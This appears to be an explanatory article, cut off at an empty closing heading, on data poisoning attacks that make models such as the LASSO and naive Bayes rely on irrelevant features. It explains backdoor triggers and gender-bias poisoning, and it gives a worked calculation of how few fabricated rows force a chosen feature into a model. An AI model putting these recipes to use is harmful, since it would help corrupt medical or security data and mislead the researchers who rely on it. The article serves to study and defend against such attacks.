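# Data poisoning attacks that make learned models depend on irrelevant features

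## Background: features, sparse models and poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, alters or removes some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model serves the attacker's purpose. Most research on poisoning is about attackers who want the model to make mistakes, but some is about attackers who want it to rely on a particular feature that is irrelevant to what it predicts.

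*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Researchers have a table of many measurements for patients who have the same disease with different severity, and they want to know which factors contribute to the severity. A drug company wants them to identify an additional factor because the finding would help it advertise a particular medicine. It adds fabricated patients to the table, and the researchers then wrongly conclude that a factor unrelated to the disease contributes to its severity.

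The table of patients is a training set. Each row is an example, each measurement is a feature, and the severity of the disease is the label the model should predict. In a spam filter, a feature might be the number of times a word occurs, and in an image it might be the brightness of one pixel. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions are close to the labels. The analyst keeps other examples back as a test set and measures the test error, which is how far the model's predictions on those examples are from their labels. When the labels are categories, people usually report test accuracy instead, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Clean data is data the attacker has not tampered with.

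Linear regression multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. If xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for patient i and θⱼ is that feature's coefficient, the predicted severity is Σⱼ θⱼxᵢⱼ. This assumes that the analyst has centred every column on zero, which removes the need for a constant term. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the training set, Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼxᵢⱼ)², where yᵢ is the true label. A feature with a coefficient of zero does not affect the prediction. The features with non-zero coefficients form the model's support, and a model with a small support is sparse.

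### Choosing a few features out of thousands

Least squares fails when a dataset has more features than samples, which is normal in genetics. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) describes the typical gene-activity dataset as having many thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. SMK, one of the datasets that Deng and colleagues use, records 19,993 genes for 187 smokers, and the task is to predict which of them have lung cancer. With so few samples, some set of coefficients will almost always reproduce every training label exactly, even if the labels were random. Infinitely many other sets fit just as well, so a perfect fit does not show which genes matter.

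The usual remedy is feature selection, which means choosing the few features that the model will use or that a study will report as important. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave two reasons for it. The first is accuracy, since shrinking some coefficients or setting them to zero adds a little bias but makes the predictions vary less from one sample to the next. The second is interpretation, since an analyst with many features often wants the smaller subset with the strongest effects. The drug company is exploiting the use of feature selection for interpretation. Its audience will read the list of selected factors and may never run the model on a new patient.

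Tibshirani's method, the LASSO, fits the coefficients and selects the features in one step. He stated it as least squares with a cap on the sum of the absolute coefficients. An equivalent form, which Deng and colleagues use, turns the cap into a penalty and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼxᵢⱼ)² + 2λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where λ, the penalty strength, is a number that the analyst sets. (They also divide the whole expression by the number of rows, which does not change the answer.)

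A case with a single feature shows why this penalty produces coefficients of exactly zero. Write c for Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ, which is large when the feature and the label rise and fall together, and s for Σᵢ xᵢ². Leaving out a constant, the LASSO minimises

sθ² − 2cθ + 2λ|θ|

If c is positive, raising θ from 0 by a tiny amount δ lowers the squared error by about 2cδ and adds 2λδ to the penalty, so it reduces their sum only if c is greater than λ. In that case, the minimum is where the slope 2sθ − 2c + 2λ equals zero, at θ = (c − λ)/s. Otherwise, the best coefficient is exactly zero. The case of negative c is symmetric. The LASSO thus leaves the feature out whenever the size of c is at most λ, and otherwise moves the least-squares coefficient c/s towards zero by λ/s.

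Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Moving a coefficient from zero to a small value δ adds δ² to that sum, and δ² is much smaller than δ, so some small move nearly always improves the fit by more than it raises the penalty. Ridge regression therefore shrinks coefficients but keeps every feature in the model, and an analyst who wants a shortlist has to rank the features by coefficient size and choose a cutoff.

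The elastic net, proposed by Zou and Hastie, combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so it still sets small coefficients to zero. Its advantage over the LASSO is that it tends to include or exclude strongly correlated features, such as genes in one biological pathway, as a group, whereas the LASSO tends to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily.

The table compares the methods on one feature, with s = 100 and λ = 20. The squared penalty has a separate strength, λ₂ = 20. The formulas are for positive c.

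| Method | What it minimises | Coefficient | If c = 30 | If c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | squared error | c/s | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ridge | squared error + λ₂ × sum of squared coefficients | c/(s + λ₂) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| LASSO | squared error + 2λ × sum of absolute coefficients | (c − λ)/s, or 0 if c ≤ λ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Elastic net | squared error + both penalties | (c − λ)/(s + λ₂), or 0 if c ≤ λ | 0.083 | 0 |

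Zou and Hastie call this version of the elastic net "naïve" because it shrinks the coefficients twice. They multiply the coefficients by 1 + λ₂ to undo part of the shrinkage (their scaling of the data makes s equal to 1). This correction does not change which features the method selects.

Even on clean data, the features selected can depend on a few rows. Tibshirani used the LASSO to predict the level of a blood protein from eight clinical measurements of men about to undergo prostate surgery. It kept the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then drew 200 resampled datasets and refitted the model on each. The middle 90 per cent of the coefficients for prostate weight included zero, so the LASSO could have dropped that measurement if the group of patients had been somewhat different. That model had only eight features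 to choose from. With 19,993 features and 187 patients, the LASSO can select at most 187 features, as Zou and Hastie point out, and a great many genes are candidates for those places.

### How an attacker reaches the training set

Every term in the sum c comes from a row of the training set, so anyone who can add rows can change c. Adding rows is often easy. Gathering and labelling data is expensive, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that many organisations take their data from outside sources they have no way of trusting.

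Attackers can poison training data through user feedback. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), an early study of poisoned feature selection, gives the example of spam filters that retrain on the emails their users label. An attacker with an account behind the same filter can send any emails to his own inbox and label them as he pleases. Malware detectors have a similar weakness. Security researchers collect malicious programs from the internet with honeypots, which are machines they leave vulnerable on purpose, and from services such as VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files. Malware writers therefore supply part of the training set. If an antivirus program assigns the labels, however, the attacker has to build files that the program will label the way he needs. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label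 poisoning.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists several real cases of data poisoning in its guide to attacks on machine learning. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after release because users had taught it to be offensive. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which caused that family to be misclassified. In each case the attackers relied on a model that kept learning from new data after its release.

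The evidence for medical data is weaker. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that the most likely attacker is an insider, because radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators all enter data as part of their ordinary work. When hospitals train a shared model by federated learning, each keeps its own records and sends only model updates, but one compromised hospital can still corrupt the model for all of them. In one of the paper's scenarios, an insider contributes 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The researchers constructed these scenarios from laboratory results on poisoning, however, and state that none is a documented incident. The drug company in Deng and colleagues' example is also hypothetical.

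### The three usual kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. NIST calls it an availability attack, because a model that is wrong often enough is useless. The crudest method is to flip labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing a fifth of the labels with random wrong ones. The test accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model for categories, fell from 90.1 to 83.0 per cent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Attackers who compute their poison do more damage. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports experiments in which poisoning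 at a rate of 20 per cent changed the drug doses that a LASSO model set for half the patients by 139 per cent. This is evidence that the LASSO gives no protection against poison aimed at its predictions. Poison aimed at its support, the list of features it selects, can be harder to notice, because it need not cause the large dose errors that would soon reveal the attack.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. For example, the attacker may want a detector to let one malicious file through. This is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because inserting several mislabeled examples is enough, as NIST notes. Researchers have therefore concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels.

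In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to some training examples and gives them all the same chosen label, so that the model learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. Khan and Abusaqer added a white square, three pixels by three, to the bottom right corner of some handwritten digits and labelled them all as zeros. With 5 per cent of the training set poisoned, logistic regression still scored 90.1 per cent on ordinary digits, the same as before the attack, but it classified 98.6 per cent of nonzero digits as zeros when they carried the square. The digits in this collection leave that corner blank, so the model had learned to depend on pixels that are irrelevant to which digit was written. In this respect a backdoor resembles the drug company's attack, though the backdoor attacker cares about the pixels only as a means of controlling the model's later answers.

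Recent papers still use this division or a similar one. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three categories to neural networks but calls indiscriminate attacks "untargeted". The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) separates attacks that reduce a model's overall usefulness from attacks that implant particular behaviours, such as backdoors. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (August 2026) covers a similar range, from flipped labels that lower overall performance to triggers that preserve accuracy on clean inputs.

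All of these schemes sort attacks by what happens to the model's predictions, which can hide what happens to its features. The first poisoning attack that NIST records, from 2006, targeted a program that wrote signatures for computer worms by looking for byte patterns that stayed the same from copy to copy. The attackers fed it suspicious-looking traffic with fake constant patterns, and the program built signatures around them. NIST classes this as an availability attack because it made the signatures useless, but it did so by making the program rely on irrelevant features. The drug company's attack fits the three kinds even less well, because its goal is defined by features instead of predictions. The company wants the model to give a non-zero coefficient to a factor whose true coefficient is zero, which makes this a feature-adding attack. It does not want to raise the model's error, has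 no particular patient in mind and will never present a trigger.

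## What counts as an irrelevant feature, and as depending on it

The drug company succeeds if a model comes to depend on an irrelevant feature. Researchers define "irrelevant" and "depend" in several ways, and an attack can succeed under one definition and fail under another.

### Four senses of "irrelevant"

The most general definition is about information. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, a paper on finding the variables that matter for an outcome, call a feature "null" if the label is independent of it given all the other features:

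P(Y | Xⱼ, all other features) = P(Y | all other features)

A feature Xⱼ is irrelevant if an analyst who already has every other measurement would learn nothing about the label Y from it. The definition takes the other measurements into account because many features are correlated with the label only through something else. Suppose one gene affects a disease and a second gene tends to be active whenever the first is. The second gene predicts the disease reasonably well by itself, but adds nothing once the first has been measured. Testing one gene at a time would make the second a false discovery. A relevant feature does not have to be a cause, however. Fever may carry information about the severity of a disease without contributing to it.

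In linear regression, people usually call a feature irrelevant if its true coefficient is zero. Deng and colleagues, for example, assume that the label is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise, and the relevant features are the ones with non-zero weights. Candès and colleagues prove that this agrees with the definition by information in a broad family of models that includes logistic regression. In logistic regression, the odds that the label is 1 are e raised to the power β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …, so feature Xⱼ multiplies the odds by e^(βⱼXⱼ). If Xⱼ can still vary when all the other features are fixed, this factor is constant only if βⱼ is zero. If the other features determine Xⱼ, the two definitions can disagree. For example, let X₂ be 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the odds depend on X₁ + X₂. The true coefficient of X₂ is 1, but X₂ adds no information about the label once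 X₁ is known.

A backdoor trigger is irrelevant in a different way, because the pattern never occurs in clean data. If the trigger is a white square in the corner of a digit image, a feature that records the square is zero for every clean image, so it carries no information about the label. We also cannot learn from the clean data what the right label would be for an image with the square. We call the square irrelevant because we know that adding it does not change which digit the image shows.

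*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which is about poisoned data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), represents this situation with a small ridge regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The trigger feature is zero on every clean example, but adding clean examples can still increase its coefficient. If every example is poisoned, the task and the trigger always occur together, and ridge regression divides the weight between them. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the attacker's behaviour, so adding them shifts weight from the task to the trigger. With ten poisoned examples in which both features and the behaviour equal 1, and a penalty strength of 10, the trigger's coefficient is 0.33 with no clean examples and 0.48 with 90 of them.

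Some triggers also occur in clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered collection tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Hats were already in the collection, though rare. An attacker may not need to poison anything, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". The researchers conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. A tennis ball is relevant to the label "tennis ball", so the problem in that case is that the model gives it too much weight.

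Finally, people call a feature irrelevant when they think it ought not to count. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. For example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction. The film's genre may well carry information about the rating in the training data. If the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then the horror films in the data will have high ratings. Whether a model should use this is a judgement about the application. For language data, *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) also distinguishes features that carry no information about the label by themselves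 from features to which predictions should be invariant. Sex and race, for example, may carry information, but many people want a model to ignore them.

### Three senses of "depends"

For the LASSO, the simplest test of dependence is whether the feature is in the support. This test suits the drug company, which only needs its factor on the list, but it treats a coefficient of 0.001 the same as one of 10.

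Another test, used by Xiao and colleagues, is whether the feature's coefficient is among the k largest in absolute value. This ranking makes sense only if the features are on a common scale, because recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction.

The remaining test is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and check whether the output changes. In a linear model, raising feature j by Δ changes the prediction by θⱼΔ, so the output changes if and only if θⱼ is non-zero. Decision trees and neural networks have no single coefficient for each feature, but an analyst can still change an input and compare the outputs.

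Setting a feature's value and merely observing it can give different answers about whether a model depends on it. Suppose a model's prediction is x₁, and a second feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, both with a standard deviation of 1 and jointly normal. Raising x₂ by one unit does not change the prediction, but real cases with x₂ one unit higher have predictions 0.9 higher on average. Popular methods for explaining predictions come in both versions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they agree only when the features are independent. Researchers disagree about which is better. Setting a value can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a tall person with tiny feet, and a model's behaviour there may not matter. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and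 found that one version did better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. To find out whether poisoning made a model use a feature, the analyst should set the value, because otherwise a model that gives the feature no weight could appear to depend on it.

### Hard cases

If the reading of gene B is a copy of the reading of a relevant gene A plus a little independent noise, B is irrelevant under the definition based on information, because it adds nothing to A. Yet B predicts the disease almost as well as A does. Without the noise, each gene is redundant given the other, so the definition makes both irrelevant. Candès and colleagues accept this oddity because exact copies are unusual and any amount of noise removes it. But 187 patients are far too few to detect a tiny amount of noise, so an analyst may be unable to tell which gene is the copy.

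Feature selection also does badly here. If two features are exact copies, the LASSO's penalty is the same whether one has a coefficient of 0.10 and the other zero, or both have 0.05, so the choice of which to select is arbitrary. Ridge regression gives the copies equal coefficients, so their order in a ranking is arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). In its experiments, two collinear features whose true effects differed by 0.10 swapped ranks 48 per cent of the time under one common attribution method and 34 per cent under another.

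Geneticists sometimes argue that selecting B is a useful mistake, because it shows that something important lies nearby on the genome. Candès and colleagues reply that the discovery is then a region, not a gene, so the analyst has to count errors by region too. An attacker who gets B selected instead of A may do little harm to predictions. But if the company's medicine acts on B and not on A, the mistake is worth a lot to the company.

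Exclusive or is the opposite case, because its two features are informative only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The label is 1 half the time whatever the value of X₁, so X₁ alone carries no information about it, and neither does X₂. Together they determine the label. The best linear model gives both features a coefficient of zero, so they would be irrelevant if a zero coefficient were the definition. They are both relevant under a definition based on information, and changing either one always changes the output of a model that has learned the rule. A zero coefficient is therefore good evidence of irrelevance only if the label follows a linear model.

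*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) tests four earlier definitions of relevance on an example with five binary features. The label is the exclusive or of X₁ and X₂, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. Intuitively, a model needs X₁ and either X₂ or X₄, while X₃ and X₅ are useless.

| A feature is relevant if … | Relevant features |
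|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the label | X₁ |
| its value changes the probability of the label | none |
| its value changes the joint probability of the label and the other features | all five |
| its value changes the probability of the label given all the other features | X₁ |

None of the four matches common sense, so John and colleagues proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it carries information given all the others, which is the condition in the last row. It is weakly relevant if it fails that condition but carries information given some subset of the others. Under this scheme, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and only X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. The drawback is that the noisy gene B also becomes weakly relevant, so selecting it would not count as an error.

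Chance correlations cause a different problem, because relevance is a property of the population and an analyst has only a sample. If all 19,993 genes in the lung cancer data were independent noise, the one that best matched the label in 187 smokers would still have a correlation of about 0.3 with it. In an extreme example from John and colleagues, each patient's record includes a social security number. A program that searches for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the diagnosis will select that number alone, since no two patients share one, even though it is useless for diagnosing new patients.

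People can exploit chance without changing any rows. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) considers a researcher who searches a large collection of variables for one that happens, in the sample, to reverse the sign of the coefficient of interest when added to a regression. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that such a variable exists tends to one. Chance can also reduce the number of patients a poisoner needs to fabricate, by bringing an irrelevant feature close to selection in the clean data. Deng and colleagues call a feature k-unstable if the LASSO leaves it out on the clean data but k added rows of limited size can bring it in.

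To detect an attack on a ridge regression model, comparing the size of a feature's coefficient with and without the poisoned rows is a better test than checking whether the coefficient is nonzero or among the k largest. Ridge regression gives almost every feature a nonzero coefficient even without an attack. Ranking the coefficients does distinguish between features, but the cutoff k is arbitrary, and a feature can enter the top k because poisoning shrank the coefficients of other features.

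### What an attacker may want from feature selection

Deng and colleagues distinguish three goals, each with a targeted variant.

| Goal | The attack succeeds if … | Targeted variant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | the model's support includes a feature outside the true support | a feature the attacker has chosen comes in |
| Removing | the model's support lacks a feature from the true support | a chosen feature drops out |
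| Flipping | the two supports differ in either direction | a chosen feature comes in or drops out |

The drug company's attack is targeted if only one factor would help to sell its medicine. If any of several hundred factors would do, the company can choose whichever is easiest to add. These definitions compare the learned model with the true model, so an attacker could count as successful without doing anything whenever the LASSO makes a mistake on clean data. Deng and colleagues avoid this in their main analysis by comparing the supports with and without poison, on data where the LASSO recovers the true features.

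Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, describe graded goals, which also make sense for models that give every feature some weight. Their attacker chooses which features to promote, suppress or leave alone, then minimises a weighted sum of squares. Squared coefficients have a positive weight for features to suppress and a negative weight for features to promote, so larger coefficients on the promoted features lower the sum. For the remaining features, the sum includes the squared change from the original coefficient. Keeping those changes small makes the attack harder to notice.

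Xiao and colleagues instead classify attacks by the damage they do to the system. An availability attack, the kind they test on malware detection, makes the selected features as bad as possible for prediction. An integrity attack changes the selection only slightly, so that the attacker can evade the classifier later. For example, a spammer might want a filter not to select the words that her emails use most, which is a removing attack. Or an attacker might force the selection of features that are trivial to change in a malicious file, then change them once the detector relies on them. This is a feature-adding attack if those features are irrelevant, but a feature that is informative on clean data would serve the attacker just as well if it is easy to alter. Xiao and colleagues also list privacy attacks, in which the attacker infers something about the training data from the selected features,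 but consider them very speculative.

### Making a classifier depend on gender

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, poison a classifier so that it relies on a sensitive attribute, which in their experiments is gender. They analyse naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is fixed. For a person with features x₁, x₂, … and sensitive attribute s, it computes a score for each possible label y and predicts the label with the higher score:

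P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = y) × P(X₂ = x₂ | Y = y) × …

The classifier estimates each probability by counting training rows. Chan and Tong code both the sensitive attribute and the label as 0 or 1, and add rows in which the two match. They keep the number of rows with each label equal, so that P(Y = y) is the same for both labels. In the theoretical version of the attack, they draw the other features at random, which makes those features less informative as the fake rows accumulate. The factor for the sensitive attribute then determines the prediction.

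Suppose a training set has 100 rows with each label, and the attribute is 1 in 60 of the rows labelled 1 and in 40 of the rows labelled 0. For a person whose attribute is 1, this factor favours label 1 by 1.5 to one. Adding 100 rows in which the attribute and label are both 1, and 100 in which both are 0, makes the attribute 1 in 160 of the 200 rows labelled 1 and in 40 of the 200 labelled 0. The factor then favours label 1 by four to one. With 900 added rows of each kind, the ratio is 24 to one. Chan and Tong prove that with enough added rows the classifier always predicts the label that matches the attribute.

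Their practical attack needs fewer rows. It trains a substitute model, finds real people for whom the prediction does not match the attribute, copies their rows with the label changed to match the attribute, and repeats. The researchers tested it on data about credit, drug use and criminal reoffending (the COMPAS dataset). They measured two gaps between men and women. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap in how often the model predicts label 1. The equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of two such gaps, one among people whose true label is 1 and the other among those whose true label is 0. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The table gives the changes when the attacker added as many rows as the training set already had.

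| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Credit | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
| Naive Bayes | Drug use | −0.41 | +0.78 | +0.83 |
| Naive Bayes | COMPAS | −0.42 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| Logistic regression | Credit | −0.24 | +0.78 | +0.83 |
| Logistic regression | Drug use | −0.24 | +0.79 | +0.83 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS | −0.28 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

Chan and Tong tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models that included decision trees and a nearest-neighbour classifier. In four of the combinations, the EOD reached its maximum of 1. At this budget, half the training set is fake and naive Bayes loses about 41 percentage points of accuracy, so the attack does not fit their description of it as stealthy and as preserving overall performance. An older attack that they used for comparison reduced naive Bayes's accuracy by only 7 to 11 points, while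 still raising the EOD by 0.31 to 0.42. A model that predicts from gender alone will inevitably lose some accuracy. By Chan and Tong's counts, such a model would be right for 61.5 per cent of people in the credit data, 58.9 per cent in the drug data and 50.8 per cent in COMPAS.

Gender is irrelevant here only in the sense that it should not count. In the clean credit dataset, 36.5 per cent of one gender and 26.8 per cent of the other have label 1. The gaps in the other two datasets, also clean, are 17.7 and 12.9 percentage points. The attack therefore exaggerates the role of a feature that already carries some information about the label, at least when considered alone, whereas the drug company wants to add a factor that carries none.

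The SPD and EOD are also imperfect measures of dependence. A model that uses height but not gender will treat men and women differently on average, although changing the gender column would not change its predictions. Conversely, if a model predicts the exclusive or of gender and an unrelated coin flip, men and women get each prediction equally often, yet changing anyone's gender changes their result. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proves more generally that a model whose predictions would stay the same if the attribute were different must satisfy certain statistical independences, but that satisfying them does not limit how strongly its predictions respond to the attribute. The large gaps that Chan and Tong report are good evidence of unfair outcomes, but measuring how much the poisoned models depend on gender itself would require changing only that column and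 counting how many predictions change.

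## How a few added rows bring an irrelevant feature into a LASSO model

When a model has only one possible feature, the LASSO leaves it out unless the absolute value of Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ is greater than λ. Much the same rule applies when the model has other features, with the model's errors replacing the labels. An attacker can use this rule to calculate how many added rows will raise a chosen feature's sum above λ in absolute value.

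### The condition for entry

Suppose the LASSO has found the coefficients θ̂ on the clean data. The residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − Σⱼ θ̂ⱼxᵢⱼ, is the model's error on row i. The residual correlation of feature j is

αⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ

This is a sum, not a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. It is large and positive if the feature tends to be high in the rows where the model's prediction is too low.

When the other coefficients are fixed, choosing the coefficient of a feature outside the support is the single-feature problem again, with the residuals as the labels and αⱼ in place of c. If |αⱼ| is at most λ, the best coefficient is zero and the feature stays out. If |αⱼ| is greater than λ, a small coefficient with the same sign as αⱼ lowers the squared error plus penalty, so the model without the feature is not optimal.

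For a feature in the support, the residual correlation is exactly λ or −λ, with the same sign as the coefficient. If its absolute value were larger than λ, moving the coefficient away from zero would improve the fit by more than it increased the penalty, and if it were smaller, moving the coefficient toward zero would reduce the penalty by more than it worsened the fit.

Checking one coefficient at a time is enough, because the squared error is smooth and convex and the penalty is a sum of terms, one for each coefficient. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives the same conditions and shows that the solution is unique with probability one if the feature values come from a continuous distribution. If the solution is not unique, the selected features can depend on the software. In one of his examples, with five rows and ten features, two algorithms solved the same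 LASSO problem, but one selected four features and the other three. The argument below assumes a unique solution.

### Rows that use a single feature

Deng and colleagues attack feature j by adding k identical rows. Each has the value 1 for feature j, 0 for every other feature, and a label b, which is 1 if αⱼ is positive and −1 if negative. Because each column averages zero, the drug company would be inventing k patients who are average except for having more of its factor and, if b is 1, more severe disease.

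Among models that give feature j a coefficient of zero, the best one on the poisoned data is still θ̂. Any such model predicts 0 for every added row, because all the other features are 0 there. Its error on each added row is b, and the squared error is 1. The k rows therefore add exactly k to the total squared error, whatever the other coefficients are.

It remains to check whether θ̂ still meets the condition for leaving feature j out. In each added row the feature is 1 and the residual is b, so the row adds b to the residual correlation. The new value is αⱼ + kb, whose size is |αⱼ| + k. If this is greater than λ, then θ̂ is no longer the LASSO's solution. No other model without feature j can be the solution either, so the feature must come in. The attack succeeds as soon as

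k > λ − |αⱼ|

An attacker who gets the sign of αⱼ wrong has to cancel the existing correlation first and needs more than λ + |αⱼ| rows.

The argument holds for any number of other features. Slightly more than λ rows are always enough to bring in a feature if the sign is right, because |αⱼ| cannot be negative. Deng and colleagues tested the attack on several real datasets, with λ set so that the LASSO selected at least ten features. The table shows the largest number of rows that any unselected feature could require. We calculated the last two columns ourselves.

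| Dataset | Clean rows | λ | Rows that are always enough | As a share of the clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (genes) | 102 | 5.1 | 6 | 5.9% |
| SMK, lung cancer (genes) | 187 | 9.35 | 10 | 5.3% |
| TOX, heart disease (genes) | 171 | 17 | 18 | 10.5% |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 50.1 | 51 | 10.1% |

The proof doesn't account for the analyst centring the columns again after the attack. The added 1s raise the feature's average, so centring cancels the effect of k²/(n + k) of the k added rows, where n is the number of clean rows. This is a tiny share when k is small compared with n. The attacker can also avoid the loss by giving half of the added rows a feature value of −1 and a label of −b. Each of these rows still adds b to the residual correlation, and the averages stay at zero.

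### A worked example

The figures in this example are our own arithmetic. The training set has 1,000 clean rows, a few relevant features and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The penalty strength λ is 65. The norm of the residuals (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 15.8, about what noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would produce.

The residual correlation of an irrelevant feature is a sum of 1,000 random products, so it is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15.8. A typical feature has a residual correlation of about 10.7 in size, but the largest of 1,000 such values has a median of 53.6. On clean data, the probability that at least one exceeds 65 is only about 4 per cent, so λ = 65 looks like a sensible choice.

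To bring in the feature with the strongest chance correlation, the attacker must make up a difference of 65 − 53.6 = 11.4, which takes 12 added rows. A typical feature takes 55, so choosing the strongest one saves 43 rows, but the attacker has to know the data to find it.

The attack needs fewer added rows when there are more irrelevant features to choose from. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows by simulation that the largest chance correlation among unrelated variables rises with their number, and that a combination of four irrelevant variables can match a target very closely. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of these maximum correlations so that researchers can test whether a discovery is better than chance. In our example, with λ still at 65, the median largest residual correlation is 42.7 for 100 irrelevant features, and the attack takes 23 rows.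 For 10,000 irrelevant features, the median is 62.9 and the attack takes 3 rows.

Entering the model is much easier than getting a large coefficient. If the new feature is uncorrelated with the selected ones, the formula for a single feature applies, with |αⱼ| + k in place of c and 1,000 + k in place of s. The size of the coefficient is

(|αⱼ| + k − λ) / (1,000 + k)

The table shows this for the feature with the strongest chance correlation. Some analysts refit the selected features by ordinary least squares to undo the LASSO's shrinkage, so the last column gives the coefficient after refitting, (|αⱼ| + k)/(1,000 + k).

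| Added rows | Share of the poisoned dataset | LASSO coefficient | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.0006 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.081 | 0.140 |
| 250 | 20.0% | 0.191 | 0.243 |
| 1,023 | 50.6% | 0.500 | 0.532 |

A coefficient of 0.0006 barely affects the predictions, and a reader might dismiss the feature. To give it a coefficient of 0.5, the attacker would need 1,023 rows, more than the whole clean dataset. But after 12 added rows, refitting gives a coefficient of 0.065, about four standard errors from zero, so an ordinary significance test would strongly support the feature. Most of that support comes from the chance correlation in the clean data, and the added rows only get the feature past the LASSO's threshold.

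If the new feature is correlated with the selected ones, it needs the same number of added rows to enter the model, but its coefficient is larger. The 1,000 in the LASSO formula becomes the sum of squares of the part of the feature's column that the selected features do not predict. For example, if they predict 80 per cent of its variance, this sum is 200, and 12 added rows produce a coefficient of 0.0028. The coefficients of the selected features also change to compensate.

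An attacker must add many more rows to remove a relevant feature than to bring in an irrelevant one. Take a relevant feature with a least-squares coefficient of 0.5 that is uncorrelated with the others. If the model left it out, its residual correlation would be 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, and the LASSO drops the feature only if this correlation falls to 65. Each added row with a feature value of 1 and a label of −1 lowers the correlation by 1, so the attacker needs 435 rows.

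Changing existing rows requires even smaller changes to the data than adding new ones. Li and colleagues, for example, let the attacker alter every label but limit the total size of the alterations. Adding 0.0115xᵢⱼ to every label would raise the residual correlation by 0.0115 × 1,000 = 11.5, enough to bring in the strongest feature. A patient one standard deviation above average on the factor would then have a recorded severity 0.0115 too high, compared with noise of 0.5. But the attacker would need access to all 1,000 records, whereas the drug company only has to contribute 12 of its own.

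### Whether other rows could do it more cheaply

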